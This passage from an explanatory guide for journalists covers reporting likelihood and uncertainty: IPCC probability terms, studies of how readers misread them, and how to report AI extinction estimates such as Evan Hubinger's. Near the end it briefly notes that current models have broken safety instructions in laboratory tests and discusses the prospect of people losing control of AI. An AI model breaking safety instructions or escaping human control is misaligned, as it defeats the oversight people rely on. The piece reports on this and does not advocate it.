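| Term | IPCC's meaning | Without numbers in the sentence | With numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Volunteers interpreted the more extreme terms as closer to 50% than intended. In a sentence about 20th-century temperatures, a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The result for "very unlikely" looks worst, but the researchers had reworded four of the six sentences containing the negative terms. Some became double negatives, such as "very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue", which would confuse many people whatever the probability.

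Putting the numerical range next to a term such as "very likely" reduced the share of readers' estimates that fell outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. Giving readers a separate table of the ranges helped less, and newspaper readers are unlikely to look one up.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger experiment from 2014, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people again read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing numbers beside the words again helped. But even with the numbers, fewer than half of the estimates for each term fell within the IPCC's range. Newsrooms should print the number every time, but they shouldn't assume that it will prevent misreading.

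Budescu would also change the ranges to fit ordinary usage. Ranges based on Americans' answers matched about 40% of Australian and British readings, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But new definitions would make future reports harder to compare with old ones.

Verma, Howgego and Padma quoted two IPCC authors who disagreed about whether to change anything. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change because, he said, policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and raised no serious objection. Their lack of objection is weak evidence that the terms are clear, because people often don't notice that they have misunderstood a familiar word, and most newspaper readers know far less about the IPCC than those policymakers do.

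Budescu and colleagues also advise authors to define events precisely. People may disagree about whether a large, abrupt change in ocean circulation is "very unlikely" because they have different ideas of "large", even if they agree on what "very unlikely" means. "AI catastrophe" is ambiguous in the same way. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people also interpret likelihood words differently depending on how bad the outcome would be, so readers may take "unlikely" to mean one thing when it describes extinction and another when it describes rain.

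### Risk or uncertainty

James Painter of Oxford's Reuters Institute prefers reporting the likelihood of harm to reporting that scientists are uncertain. Readers who learn that the sea has a one-in-twenty chance of flooding the town may ask what a wall would cost, while those who learn only that scientists are unsure how far the sea will rise may want to wait for a better answer. According to the University of Oxford's *Climate change news reports focus on 'disaster' or 'uncertainty'*, talking about risk should move policymakers from arguing over conclusive proof to comparing the costs and risks of different policies. This would also make it harder for people who manufacture doubt to use uncertainty as a reason for delay.

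*Climate Change in the Media* (Painter, 2013) examined about 350 newspaper articles from six countries for four messages, which Eco-Business' *What's the best way of communicating climate change uncertainties?* lists as disaster, uncertainty, opportunity and explicit risk. Disaster and uncertainty dominated. *Disaster, uncertainty, opportunity or risk?* studied television coverage of the IPCC's 2013 and 2014 reports in five European countries. Disaster was the strongest message and explicit risk the least common, although the IPCC had emphasised risk management.

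Painter's categories can't show whether a story was accurate. He counted both ranges of projections and opposing experts as "uncertainty", which groups careful reporting with false balance. A story could count as "explicit risk" if it mentioned odds or probabilities, so one that led with a 10% chance of extinction would qualify even if the number had little basis.

Painter also told Future Earth that reporters need to report both probability and confidence, particularly for unlikely events with severe effects. Policymakers may ignore a danger if they hear only that its probability is low, but take notice if scientists are highly confident that the effects would be major. This is harder to apply to AI. Nobody doubts that extinction would be a disaster, but researchers can't say with high confidence whether its probability is low.

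### What a p(doom) leaves out

A p(doom) is usually one person's judgment, often without a defined event or date. Like a p(doom), an IPCC likelihood can be a percentage and can rest on expert judgment, but it comes from a team that reviews published evidence about a stated event and explains how it reached its rating.

Axios listed three estimates of AI risk together in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton had given a 10–20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is the highest, but he may not be the most worried about extinction, because things could go really badly without everyone dying.

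*Varieties of Doom*, a forum essay, objects to merging different outcomes in this way, using the hypothetical example of a 20% p(doom) for the greenhouse effect in 1900. The IPCC has never published a single number like that for climate change. It gives separate ratings for heatwaves, sea level and other effects, and reporters have conveyed the danger without an overall probability of doom.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. One remedy they suggest is for each author to write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

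Some critics want people at AI companies to stop publishing numbers for existential risk. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a percentage from somebody with "alignment science lead" in their title sounds like an expert estimate based on evidence. But nobody has a record of predicting extinction, and these numbers don't come from data or a model. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, also objects that Evan Hubinger only left college in 2019. This objection is weaker, because a longer career wouldn't have given Hubinger past cases of AI-caused extinction to learn from.

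Reporters can publish a numerical estimate of AI risk as evidence of how worried the speaker is. Gold would let researchers warn people in words instead, but somebody who says that AI "could" kill everyone might put the chance at 1% or 90%. Budescu's volunteers disagreed widely even about the meaning of words with official definitions.

### Hubinger's 10%

Hubinger's September 2026 post is a good test because he gave more detail than many people do. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing "AI could kill all humans" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The table lists what a news story should include.

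| Element | What Hubinger wrote | What a reporter should add or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | How it would happen, which he didn't spell out |
| Period | The next decade | The end date, September 2036 |
| Conditions | None attached to the number, though he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Whether he assumes that companies carry on as they are |
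| Basis | "I personally think" | That this is a personal judgment, and what would change it |
| Interests | He works at Anthropic | That the company was preparing to sell shares |

Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to Gaydio. He fears that AI will soon help build much more capable systems, so almost all of his 10% concerns systems that don't exist yet. Leaving out his remark about present models could make readers afraid of the chatbot on their phone, but quoting it alone would hide his main warning.

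Several outlets altered Hubinger's estimate. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped "more than" from its headline, and its summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the post as Axios quotes it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" but attached the probability to "could". Read literally, that headline gives the chance that extinction is possible, whereas Hubinger was estimating the chance that it happens.

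Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger's figure was close to the 10% that AI researchers gave in 2022 for a disaster caused by losing control of AI. But the survey question set no ten-year limit and included outcomes short of extinction. A 10% chance spread evenly over 50 years would be only about 2% per decade, roughly a fifth of Hubinger's estimate.

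It is unclear whether what Hubinger wrote helps or hurts his employer, Anthropic. Nolan reported that the company's valuation could approach $2 trillion. According to GDN Online, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, suspected that some of the warnings were marketing, but she also said she would plead with investors not to put money into such a company. Reporters should disclose the planned share sale without claiming to know how it affected what Hubinger wrote.

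A short version could read:

> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036. He considers today's models low-risk but fears much more capable ones. The figure is his personal judgment, and he did not explain how extinction would happen. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest reporting both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't, because people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. A reporter could add that Hubinger puts the chance that AI doesn't kill everyone by then at less than 90%.

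### Ten estimates, three headlines

Collecting more estimates creates another problem. Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 10%, 30% and 90%.

| Summary | Calculation | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The answers add up to 150, and 150 ÷ 10 = 15 | "Experts see 15% chance of extinction" |
| Median | Halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 3% and 5% | "Experts see 4% chance of extinction" |
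| Range | From the lowest answer to the highest | "Extinction risk could be as high as 90%, experts say" |

All three headlines use correct figures, but none describes the group well. Eight of the ten researchers gave an answer below the mean of 15%. Without the person who said 90%, the mean would fall to less than 7%, while the median would fall only from 4% to 3%. The median is therefore the safer single number to report, but it doesn't show that two researchers are very worried.

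A reporter could instead write, "Half of the ten put the chance at 3% or less, and eight put it at 10% or less, but one said 90%." This is slightly longer, but it shows that the researchers disagree. The figures are still ten people's opinions, and averaging them doesn't produce a measurement of the risk.

### Should AI assessments use the IPCC's scales?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "may" (as in "may lead to catastrophic outcomes"), "could" and "likely" in the executive summary of its preliminary report without giving probabilities or levels of confidence. According to Davila Montenegro, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that the evidence has serious gaps. In the IPCC's vocabulary, that might be "limited evidence, low agreement".

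Changes in an assessment are hard to follow when its words for likelihood are undefined. If the UN panel writes "may" again next year, reporters won't know whether its members have become more worried. With defined terms, the panel would also have to specify each event, and journalists could quote something more precise than the most dramatic phrase in a press release.

The main objection is that a likelihood for extinction would give a guess the authority of the UN. Newspapers would put the percentage in the headline and leave out that confidence in it was low, much as they dropped the IPCC's range when they announced that the world had 12 years left. Ratings could also go out of date within months, because AI changes quickly.

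These are good reasons not to publish a UN p(doom), but the IPCC's rules wouldn't call for one. When a process is poorly understood, as extinction from AI is at present, the rules have authors describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. The panel could still give levels of confidence for findings about current models, such as that they have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests. It could reserve likelihoods for narrow predictions that people can check within a year or two, such as that the next generation of models will break such instructions less often in a specified test.

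The panel could then rate the same claims every year. If it moved "people are likely to lose control of advanced AI" from "limited evidence, low agreement" to "medium evidence, medium agreement", reporters could write that the case had become stronger without inventing a percentage.
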